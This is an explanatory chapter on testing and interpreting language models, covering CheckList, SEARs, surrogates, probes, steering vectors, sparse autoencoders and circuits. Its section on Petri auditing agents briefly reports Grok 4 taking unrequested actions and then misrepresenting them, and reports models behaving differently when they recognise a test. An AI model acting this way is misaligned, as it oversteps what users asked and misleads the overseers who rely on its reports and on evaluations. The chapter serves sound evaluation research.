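Ribeiro and colleagues created CheckList, a method and software tool for writing tests in bulk. Users fill in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels. An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the model's prediction, such as replacing one city with another. A directional test changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline shouldn't make the model rate it more positively. Invariance and directional tests don't need labels, so they work on any collection of real text.

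Templates produce the simple sentences. One template is "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}." If the negation is "didn't" or "can't say I", the verb is "love" or "like", and the thing is "food", "flight" or "service", the template produces 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". All of them should be labelled negative, and the failure rate is the share that the model labels as something else. With a longer set of words, Google's sentiment service had a failure rate of 76.4%.

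The toy model would fail on all 12 sentences. None contains the separate word "not", so each scores 0.5 and comes out positive. If the template used "did not" instead, every sentence would score −0.5 and the model would pass. The 12 failures alone wouldn't show that the model can't handle negation at all, because part of the problem is that it doesn't recognise contractions.

The table shows failure rates from other CheckList tests of three commercial services and the two research models.

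| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" should not be negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not be negative | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Changing a location should not change the label | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Adding a negative phrase should not raise the score | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

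These figures describe systems from 2019 and 2020, so they are out of date. The team behind Microsoft's service already tested its model carefully, but in about five hours with CheckList it found many bugs it hadn't known about. In a separate study, 18 people had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who used the abilities and templates in CheckList found an average of 6.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those without help.

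### Negation tests on recent models

Much newer models still fail simple tests of negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adds "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks, which gives 105,048 minimal pairs after filtering. A model fails if it answers "Madrid" to both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?"

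In cases where the model had answered the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer 48.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 60.3% of the time. The rate also depended heavily on the questions. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 73.7% on one set of questions about images but 34.9% on one set of reasoning questions.

People rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain, and a model may treat the "not" as a typo. The overall rates are therefore a poor guide to how often negation causes trouble in ordinary use, but the pattern of failures is more informative. Across six open-weight models, a model was more likely to repeat its original answer when it was more confident in that answer, and when it usually gave that answer to negated questions. For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" when asked what isn't a country's capital is more likely to fail when the country is France.

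A failure rate also doesn't distinguish a model that ignores "not" from one that reacts to it too weakly. Suppose the logit for "Madrid" is 6 points higher than the logit for "Paris" on the original question, but only 1 point higher after "not" is added. The answer is still "Madrid", even though the negation reduced the gap by 5 points. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found this kind of shift in several models. The models did much worse on negated prompts than on the originals, but the logit difference consistently moved in the right direction.

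Minimal pairs are harder to score when the right answer is a matter of opinion. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 series, on 14 moral dilemmas. Each model had to agree or disagree with a proposal such as "They should override the refusal" and with its negation, "They should not override the refusal". Agreement between models fell from 73% on the original proposals to 59% on the negated ones.

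The agree-or-disagree measure counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. But someone who thinks the action is allowed but not required can consistently reject both "should" and "should not". People who read a sample of the responses found that the measure had overcounted genuine support by 38%. They confirmed that the models' positions were unstable, but the size of the effect depended partly on the scoring.

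### Finding rules that change predictions

All of these tests require a person to think of the difficulty. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced SEARs, a method that searches for rewordings that make a model err.

The search starts by translating a text into another language and back to produce paraphrases. If a paraphrase changes the model's prediction, the software turns the difference into several candidate replacement rules. For example, if "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?", the rules might replace "What" with "Which" everywhere or only before a noun. The software then discards rules that often change the meaning. Replacing every "What" fails this check because it produces questions like "Which is he doing?"

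Finally, it looks for a small set of rules R that maximises

Σₓ max_{r∈R} S(x, r(x)) × A(x, r(x)).

The sum runs over inputs x that the model originally got right, and r(x) is x after applying rule r. S measures how well the rule preserves the meaning, and A is 1 if the new text counts as a paraphrase and changes the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Each input counts only once, for its best rule, so a rule adds nothing if the other rules in the set already cover the same mistakes equally well. A person then rejects any rules that still alter the meaning.

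Some of the rules were surprisingly trivial. Replacing "movie" with "film" made a sentiment classifier get 2% of its previously correct predictions wrong, and replacing "is" with "was" did the same for 4%. For a model that answers questions about images, replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun made 3.9% of previously correct answers wrong. Its training data had no questions beginning with "Which".

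Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 experts to write their own rules. These rules turned 3.0% of the image model's correct predictions into mistakes, and 3.3% of the sentiment classifier's. The SEARs that the same experts accepted did so for 14.2% and 10.9%. Experts were still needed to filter the SEARs, since they accepted fewer than 9 of the 20 proposed for the image model.

After the researchers applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained the models, error rates on the reworded texts fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for the image model and to 3.4% for the sentiment classifier. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed. The rules therefore pointed to faults people could fix. But the retraining and the test used the same rules, so the results don't show whether the models became better at handling other rewordings.

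Madsen and colleagues classify SEARs as global explanations, but each rule covers only one weakness. For example, knowing that "film" causes mistakes in 2% of cases reveals little about how the classifier makes its other predictions.

### Fitting a simpler model to the whole dataset

A global surrogate is a simple model h, such as a short list of rules or a linear formula, fitted to the outputs of the original model f on a representative sample. The correct labels don't matter, because the aim is to reproduce f's behaviour, including its mistakes.

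Take the shop from the SHAP example, where half of the reviews contain "good" and a tenth contain "not", independently of each other. The linear formula that best fits the toy model's scores on these reviews is

h = 0.65 + 1.7g − 2.5n.

One measure of agreement is the share of new inputs on which both models give the same label. Here it is 100%, because h is also above zero exactly when a review doesn't contain "not". For scores, a common measure is

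R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − h(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the average of the original model's scores. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For this surrogate it is 0.86.

Despite the high agreement, the surrogate is wrong about how "good" and "not" interact. It implies that "good" always adds 1.7, when "good" lowers the score by 1 in reviews that contain "not". Only 5% of the shop's reviews contain both words, so this error barely affects either measure.

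High agreement can also be easy to achieve. A surrogate that labelled every review positive would match the toy model 90% of the time in this shop, so any agreement figure needs to be compared with a simple baseline like this. If "refund" appeared in exactly the same sampled reviews as "not", a surrogate that used "refund" would agree perfectly with the model on that sample, even though the model uses "not".

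New inputs can expose some of these errors. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) gives the example of the rule "contains the word 'dog'", where only a test with "DOG" shows whether capital letters matter. The paper also points out that a model could check for either "lizard" or a made-up word, "zyrpluk", and would appear to follow the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" unless someone tested "zyrpluk".

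Even if the two models gave the same answer to every possible input, they could still calculate those answers in different ways, just as the toy formula can be written with or without brackets.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Another approach is to ask a language model to compare two sets of outputs and describe the difference in words. This can describe, for example, how a chatbot's answers changed after an update, which a linear formula can't do well. The model proposes descriptions, which are then tested on outputs it hasn't seen, and the results are scored.

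Suppose a developer collects answers from the old and new versions of a chatbot to the same prompts. A language model reads 20 answers from each version and proposes 50 possible differences, one of which is "asks the user a clarifying question". For the test, another model reads new answers without knowing which version wrote them and judges whether the description applies to each. The score of a description d is

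(1/|A|) Σ_{a∈A} c(d, a) − (1/|B|) Σ_{b∈B} c(d, b),

where A and B are the new sets of answers, and c is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. If 45 of 100 answers from the new version ask a clarifying question, compared with 20 of 100 from the old version, the score is 0.25. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference for a description chosen in advance.

The new answers are necessary because the proposer can easily find patterns in noise. If the 50 descriptions were unrelated and each really applied to half of each version's answers, the best-looking description would still typically show a difference of about 35 percentage points in samples of 20 answers per version. That difference would usually disappear on new answers.

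*Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that language models may rate their own outputs too favourably, so the judge is another possible source of error. The paper also mentions checking whether a description helps someone predict the behaviour, or whether the method recovers a known difference. A description that passes these tests can still be misleading about the cause. For example, the new version may ask more questions, give more examples and apologise more only because its answers are longer.

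People can also propose the descriptions. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) tested a car's voice-style assistant built on GPT-5 and grouped its failures into clusters. A review of 20 tests per cluster, with help from a BMW expert, identified five types of failure, including ignoring part of a request and confirming changes that the assistant hadn't made. The expert considered all five realistic. These descriptions are useful to a developer, but showing that they also predict failures would require new requests.

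### Auditing agents

Templates work well for short sentences but less well for behaviour that develops over a long conversation. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one language model to test another. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then talks to the model being tested, playing the user and making up the results of any tools. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception, and researchers can read the conversations behind any unusual scores.

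Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seed instructions with two different auditors, which produced 362 transcripts for each model. Three judges scored every transcript. Grok 4 had an unusually high score for deceiving users. The researchers read its transcripts and found that it often took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when asked, which is a much more useful description than the score.

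The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on the mix of seeds, which Anthropic describes as largely arbitrary. Adding more seeds that tempt a model to lie would raise its average deception score even if the model stayed the same.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, which reduced signs of this recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But the changes also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models apparently missed them. These models' lower scores for taking unrequested action therefore don't necessarily mean they would behave better outside the test.

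The length of the conversations matters too. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare versions of GPT-4.1 trained on differently filtered data. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the version trained on unfiltered data scored 2.95 and the version trained on data filtered by the paper's own method scored 2.91. The order reversed when the conversations were limited to 10 turns instead of 30. Each version went through 1,500 audits, but these covered only 15 kinds of failure. Scores for the same kind tended to be similar, so the evidence was weaker than 1,500 independent tests would provide.

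*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred Petri to an independent nonprofit in May 2026. The version released at the same time has an add-on that can test a model with its real instructions and surrounding software. Other methods can also build on Petri's results. In *AuditBench* (2026), for example, an investigating agent can read Petri's summaries and transcripts.

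### When a test becomes an explanation

Researchers disagree about whether tests like these count as interpretability. Ribeiro and colleagues list "lack of interpretability" among the problems that CheckList can't directly address. Madsen and colleagues argue that developers need explanations because they usually can't anticipate every failure. A fairness test, for example, requires a list of groups to protect, and the list will probably be incomplete.

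Singh and colleagues define interpretation more broadly, as extracting relevant knowledge about relationships in data or in what a model has learned. Their methods for understanding a whole model include testing it with carefully designed tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. Søgaard also includes challenge sets in his classification, but as local methods.

The broad definition is reasonable, but it would make almost any test result an explanation. A developer can learn from a failure rate that a model fails. The developer also needs to know which inputs cause the failures to explain them, even without looking inside the model. Another CheckList experiment shows the difference. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT model sentences like the ones below and asked who had the job.

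| Example sentence | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| John is not a doctor, Mary is. | 89.1% |
| Mary is not a doctor, John is. | 3.2% |
| John is not a secretary, Mary is. | 4.0% |
| Mary is not a secretary, John is. | 60.5% |

Taken separately, these four rates suggest that the model tends to choose the man as the doctor and the woman as the secretary, whatever the sentence says. Their average, 39%, would suggest only that the model has trouble with negation. Tests with other jobs, such as engineer and nurse, could prove this explanation wrong. It doesn't show how the network represents the stereotype or why the word "not" fails to override it.

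## Describing behaviour over a dataset from the model's internals

Anyone who can see the toy sentiment model's formula, z = 0.5 + 2g − n − 3gn, can tell from the −3 that "not" turns "good" from praise into criticism. This is true of every possible review, so they don't need to run the model on any.

People can't read a large network in this way. At one weight per second, reading Llama 3.1 405B would take nearly 13,000 years. More fundamentally, its weights don't come with labels such as "good" or "not". Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that a single neuron (one number in a list of activations) often responds to several unrelated concepts. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a combination of neurons.

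Suppose a model with two neurons represents "good" as (1, 0), "not" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "film" as (−0.5, −0.87). All three words change the first neuron's value, so you couldn't tell from a weight of −3 on that neuron how the model treats any one of them.

Researchers therefore run the model on many texts, record its activations and look for patterns. The patterns they find depend on which texts they choose, whereas the −3 is the same for any collection of reviews.

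### Probes and control tasks

To train a probe, a researcher first labels a collection of texts, for example by marking each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. The researcher then runs the model on the texts, records the activations for each word at one layer, and fits a small classifier to predict the labels from them. A linear probe calculates softmax(Ah + b), where h is the list of activations and training sets the numbers in A and b. Finally, the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on new texts.

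High accuracy doesn't necessarily show that the model has learned about parts of speech, because the probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this objection in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For example, suppose the toy model's only activations were g and n. A probe with an extra layer could learn to detect reviews that contain exactly one of the two words, although the toy model never calculates this.

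Hewitt and Liang's solution is a control task, in which each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always have tag 17. There is no rule to learn, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They measured selectivity for ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, using 45 part-of-speech tags.

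| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Extra layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Extra layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 extra neurons learns random tags nearly as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means that researchers can't tell whether the probe relied on irrelevant patterns. It doesn't prove that the activations lack the property.

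Measuring selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise tags.

This also reveals a weakness in control tasks, because accuracy on random tags then depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method for a similar reason. Its proposed probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the paper, although other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. Selectivity is better as a warning about a probe than as an exact measure of how much the probe itself learned.

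Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to rule out particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The control probes therefore learned from labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average gap was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

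### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Even a selective probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. One way to test this is to remove a property from the activations and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) and found no correlation between how well a probe could predict a property and how much BERT relied on that property to predict words.

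Newer models have the same problem. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods could recover the broader category a concept belongs to from the activations of four models. But in Qwen3 14B, changing the activations along the directions that carried this information often had little effect on the words the model predicted.

A probe may also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then listed the features most closely aligned with the probe and those with the largest gradients for the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 of the top 200 features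 appeared on both lists.

Removing 16 of the shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 features that appeared only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller on statements the researchers hadn't used to choose the features, where removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

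When removing the shared features changed the model's answer, the change was nearly always from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct. Removing them therefore didn't make the model honest. The features affected the answer, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the model's knowledge of the truth.

### Concept vectors and steering vectors

A probe's direction can also help measure how much a concept affects a model's predictions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a method for this called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A researcher collects examples of a concept, such as photos of striped objects, and a set of random examples, then trains a linear classifier to separate the model's activations on the two sets. The concept vector, v, is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the examples of the concept.

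The next step is to calculate how quickly the output f changes as an activation h moves in the direction of v. This rate is ∇f(h) · v, the gradient multiplied by the concept vector. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) gives a version of the TCAV score that averages the rate over D_k, the inputs that the model assigns to class k:

(1/|D_k|) Σ ∇f(hₓ) · v.

Suppose the toy model's activations are g and n and the concept is negation, so v is (0, 1). The rate for each review is −1 − 3g. The score for the positive class is −2.5 if half of the reviews that the model labels positive contain "good", and −4 if all of them do. The score therefore describes how the model treats negation in a particular collection of reviews.

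Any two groups of examples will produce a vector, even if the difference between them is meaningless. Researchers therefore calculate the same score for random examples and use a statistical test to check whether the concept's score differs from the random scores by more than chance would explain.

TCAV measures the effect of a tiny change. Steering makes a larger change to the activations and runs the remaining layers to see what happens. The simplest steering vector is the average activation over texts that express a concept minus the average over contrasting texts. A researcher adds a multiple of it to the activation:

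h′ = h + λv.

A positive λ strengthens the concept and a negative λ moves the activation towards its opposite. Companies could use this to control a model's writing, and auditors can use it to test whether a decision depends on something it shouldn't.

### Auditing for bias with steering vectors

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (January 2026), Cyberey, Ji and Evans used steering to look for gender and racial bias in simulated decisions about criminal trials, credit, university admissions and medical diagnoses. They tested three general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion weights, along with specialised models for law, finance and medicine.

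The gender vector came from sentences ChatGPT had written to reflect gender stereotypes, and the race vector from pairs of texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The researchers weighted each text by how strongly the model itself associated it with one group or the other.

For the credit test, they gave each model 1,000 applicant profiles with the gender set to "unknown". Before steering, they removed any gender signal that was already in the activation:

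h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv.

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far h already lies in that direction from a neutral activation. They repeated this with λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2, fitted a straight line to the model's outputs, and used its slope as their measure of bias. A slope of zero would mean that strengthening the concept had no overall effect on the decision.

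They compared this with a standard black-box test, which writes "female" or "male" in the profile and measures the difference in the average result. The table shows both measures for predictions of bad credit, and the results of a second black-box test, which inserts first names given almost entirely to girls or to boys. The figures are in percentage points, and a negative number means the model predicted bad credit less often for women.

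| Model | "Female" or "male" in the profile | Strongly gendered names | Slope from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

The standard test found almost no bias in Llama, while steering found a substantial effect. Testing with names also revealed a large difference, which supports the steering result. An auditor with black-box access could therefore have found the bias, but would have had to choose the right names. When the researchers included names less strongly associated with one gender, the difference shrank to 1.26 points or less.

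The sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable, because the black-box tests measure the whole difference between women and men, while the slope measures the effect of raising λ by 1. Going from −1 to 1 would change Llama's prediction by about 10 points if the response were linear. The strength of the gender signal at λ = 1 also depends on the texts used to scale the vector, and Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that these texts may not resemble the inputs in a real audit.

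Two checks suggest that steering didn't simply create bias wherever it was applied. In the admissions and medical tasks, most models showed little bias by either method. In the credit task, steering barely changed how much the decision depended on other information, such as the applicant's credit history.

The results for criminal trials are harder to interpret. The only evidence in each case was something the defendant had said, in one of the two dialects. For Saul-7B, a legal model, switching the dialect changed the conviction rate by less than 3 points, while steering towards the black racial concept gave a slope of almost 20. But a second race vector, based on texts in which people wrote as themselves or as someone of another race, gave a slope of only 4.6. The two vectors came from different layers and had different scales, so the slope of almost 20 is not a reliable estimate of the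 model's bias.

When the researchers described the defendant as black or white in the prompt, all four models convicted black defendants less often, by 6 to 15 points. Steering had indicated the opposite effect in all four. Cyberey and colleagues see this as a sign that black-box tests are inconsistent. The models may instead respond differently to a dialect than to an explicit mention of race, in which case no single score, from steering or from prompts, can describe their racial bias.

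### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors require researchers to choose a concept in advance, but with a sparse autoencoder they can look for concepts without listing them first. The autoencoder learns a large collection of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them.

The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature values, z₁, …, z_m, most of which are zero. The decoder then reconstructs the activation as

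ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and b is a constant. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + c(|z₁| + … + |z_m|)

over a large collection of texts. The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features. A larger c gives shorter descriptions but less accurate ones. Some versions instead fix the number of features that can be active at once.

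In the earlier example, two neurons represented "good", "not" and "film". An ideal autoencoder would learn three features, one for each word, and would describe the activation (1, 0) as "good" alone. Real autoencoders are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained some with 73,728 features on a layer of Gemma-2-2B that represents each token with 2,304 numbers.

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and asking a person or a language model what those texts have in common. If the top texts are all variations on "not good", the label might be "criticism". But the feature may also respond, less strongly, to "not bad" and "not today", and then "negation" would be a better label.

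A label therefore needs testing on other texts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes a common test in which one language model writes the label and a second uses it to predict whether the feature will be active on new texts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) counts a label based only on selected examples as weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if it included near misses, such as critical reviews without negation, and showed that the label doesn't fit other features equally well.

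Even an accurate label doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but they mostly found the common features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%.

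Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones. In one version, the feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features, and the ordinary ones 0.90. In a test of whether features could change one fact without affecting others, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

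This result undermines the tests more than the autoencoders. The partly random autoencoders could still learn in other ways, so some of their features may have been meaningful. But if the tests score them about the same as fully trained ones, a high score isn't good evidence that training found the right features.

Chanin reached a similar conclusion about SAEBench, a widely used set of tests. On two of the six measures he examined, an autoencoder could score worse the longer it trained, and he recommends that researchers stop using those two measures. Even the most reliable measure distinguished poorly between similar autoencoders.

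Simpler methods also often work as well or better when the goal is known. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison in which researchers tried to control which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote in. A steering vector made directly from the activations scored 84.5, and one made from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two vectors acted on different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

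After reviewing 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe to predict a known property, or with a direct steering vector to control an output. They consider autoencoders more useful when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for or wants to use the same features for many questions.

### Circuits

Features and probes describe what a model represents. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, the circuit GPT-2 small uses to work out which of two people is receiving something. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

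GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers, each with 12 heads that independently move information between tokens. The researchers created many sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They used a form of activation patching to find the heads that directly affected the answer, then worked backwards to find the heads that affected those.

The resulting circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass on this information and make a third group attend less to "John", so that it copies the remaining name to the output. Two heads make the correct answer less likely.

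To measure how well the circuit explains the behaviour, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three different names. They then compared the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" with and without this change:

faithfulness = circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference.

The full model's average difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 3.10, so the score was 87%. The small networks between the attention layers kept running throughout, so the 26 heads didn't produce this score alone.

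The researchers also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by ignoring the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% without it. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

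A high faithfulness score doesn't mean that a circuit is complete. When the researchers disabled the main heads that copy names, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They included these backup heads in the circuit, but it still failed their hardest test, because removing some sets of heads from the circuit produced very different results from removing the same sets from the full model.

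The score also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several reasonable ways. Disabling individual connections instead of whole heads could give a score above 100%, which means the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Other choices gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name. Even with the original method, scores varied widely between prompts. The 87% is an average over the templates, so the circuit may poorly explain the model's answer to any one sentence.

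A circuit can also combine different ways of solving a task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. On a scale where 1 means matching the full model, the circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. But a circuit found using only addition scored −0.17 on the boxes, and one found using only the boxes scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit scored high on both tasks because it contained parts of both single-task circuits.

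The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of prompt sets that differed only in details such as wording or complexity. The circuit from each set also worked on the other in only 43 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one before looking for circuits, and treating the groups as hypotheses about where the model uses different methods.

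## Whether explanations of single instances add up to a claim about a dataset

A developer who has an instance explanation for each of 1,000 reviews will probably want to average them. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) point out in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that scientists often do this. They average the sizes of a feature's SHAP values over many inputs and then ignore the features with the lowest averages. The reasoning behind this has three premises and a conclusion:

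1. Each instance explanation is faithful.
2. The explained inputs are representative of the dataset.
3. Averaging keeps the information that matters.
4. Therefore, the average describes how the model behaves on the dataset.

### What averaging removes

In the toy sentiment model, leave-one-out deletion gives "good" a score of +2 in the review "good" and −1 in "not good". Suppose a dataset contains only these two reviews, in some proportion, and a developer explains every one. The scores are exact and cover the whole dataset, so if their average is misleading, the cause must be the averaging.

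| Reviews in the dataset | Average score for "good" | Average ignoring signs | Average Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine "good" for each "not good" | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.85 |
| equal numbers | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| two "not good" for each "good" | 0 | 1.33 | 1 |

In the last row, "good" averages zero, the same as a word the model ignores, although deleting it would change the score of every review. Averaging absolute values keeps positive and negative effects from canceling but hides their direction. The result would also be 1.33 if "good" raised every score by 1.33 or lowered every score by 1.33.

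It is more informative to report that "good" adds 2 in a third of the reviews and subtracts 1 in the rest. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) similarly sorts instance attributions into groups and reports each group separately. Someone still has to notice that "not" separates the two groups.

Averages also depend on which inputs they include. If "good" added 2 in one review out of 100 and didn't occur in the others, its average would be 0.02 over all the reviews and 2 over the reviews that contain it. *NormLime* (2019) averages only over the explanations that use a feature. This is better for finding rare words with large effects, but worse for finding what drives most predictions.

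In *ExSum*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) tested word averages on a version of BERT that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. They averaged each word's score across LIME explanations of 500 examples and predicted that its score in new examples would fall within a fixed range around that average. The predictions covered 82% of the words in about 40,000 new examples and were right for 84% of the words they covered. Eleven handwritten rules with equally precise predictions covered every word and were right 90% of the time. Unlike the averages, the rules could take context into account, such as whether a word appeared in both questions.

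Averaging can also combine circuits that should stay separate. Researchers usually find a circuit by scoring every connection on each prompt, averaging the scores and keeping the connections with the highest averages. Rai and colleagues did this with their mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes. Of the connections in the resulting circuit, 15% were in the circuit for addition but not the one for boxes, 55% were in the circuit for boxes but not the one for addition, and 28% were in both.

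### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

Averaging reduces random errors, such as those from LIME's random choice of altered texts. Averaging doesn't help if every explanation has the same fault. For example, leave-one-out misses the effect of repeated words. If a shop's customers always wrote "good" twice, the word's average would be 0 whether or not the scores kept their signs, and explaining more reviews wouldn't change that.

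SHAP can fail in a similar way. The most widely used version fills in missing features with values from other inputs, even if the resulting combination never occurs in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a model that takes two features, with data points that all lie on a ring. The output depends on both features, but the first has a SHAP value of 0 at every data point. This is possible because the calculation also uses points off the ring, where the researchers chose the model's outputs to cancel the first feature's effect.

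They designed this example to fail, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. They also proved that, if the data is a table with one column per feature, shuffling each column separately before calculating the SHAP values prevents the problem, so a feature with a small average really has little effect. For text, this would mean testing combinations of words that nobody would write.

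Two methods can also give different averages without either being wrong. In the last row of the table, "good" averages 0 by leave-one-out and 1 by Shapley values. Dembinsky and colleagues note that explanation methods can conflict on the same prediction, and that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this kind of disagreement between two attribution methods on six tasks and five models. With each method, they found the attention heads and small networks that mattered for each example, then built a circuit for the task from those that mattered in at least half of the examples. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. For one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected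 the result more than the choice of task.

### Generalising from a few explanations

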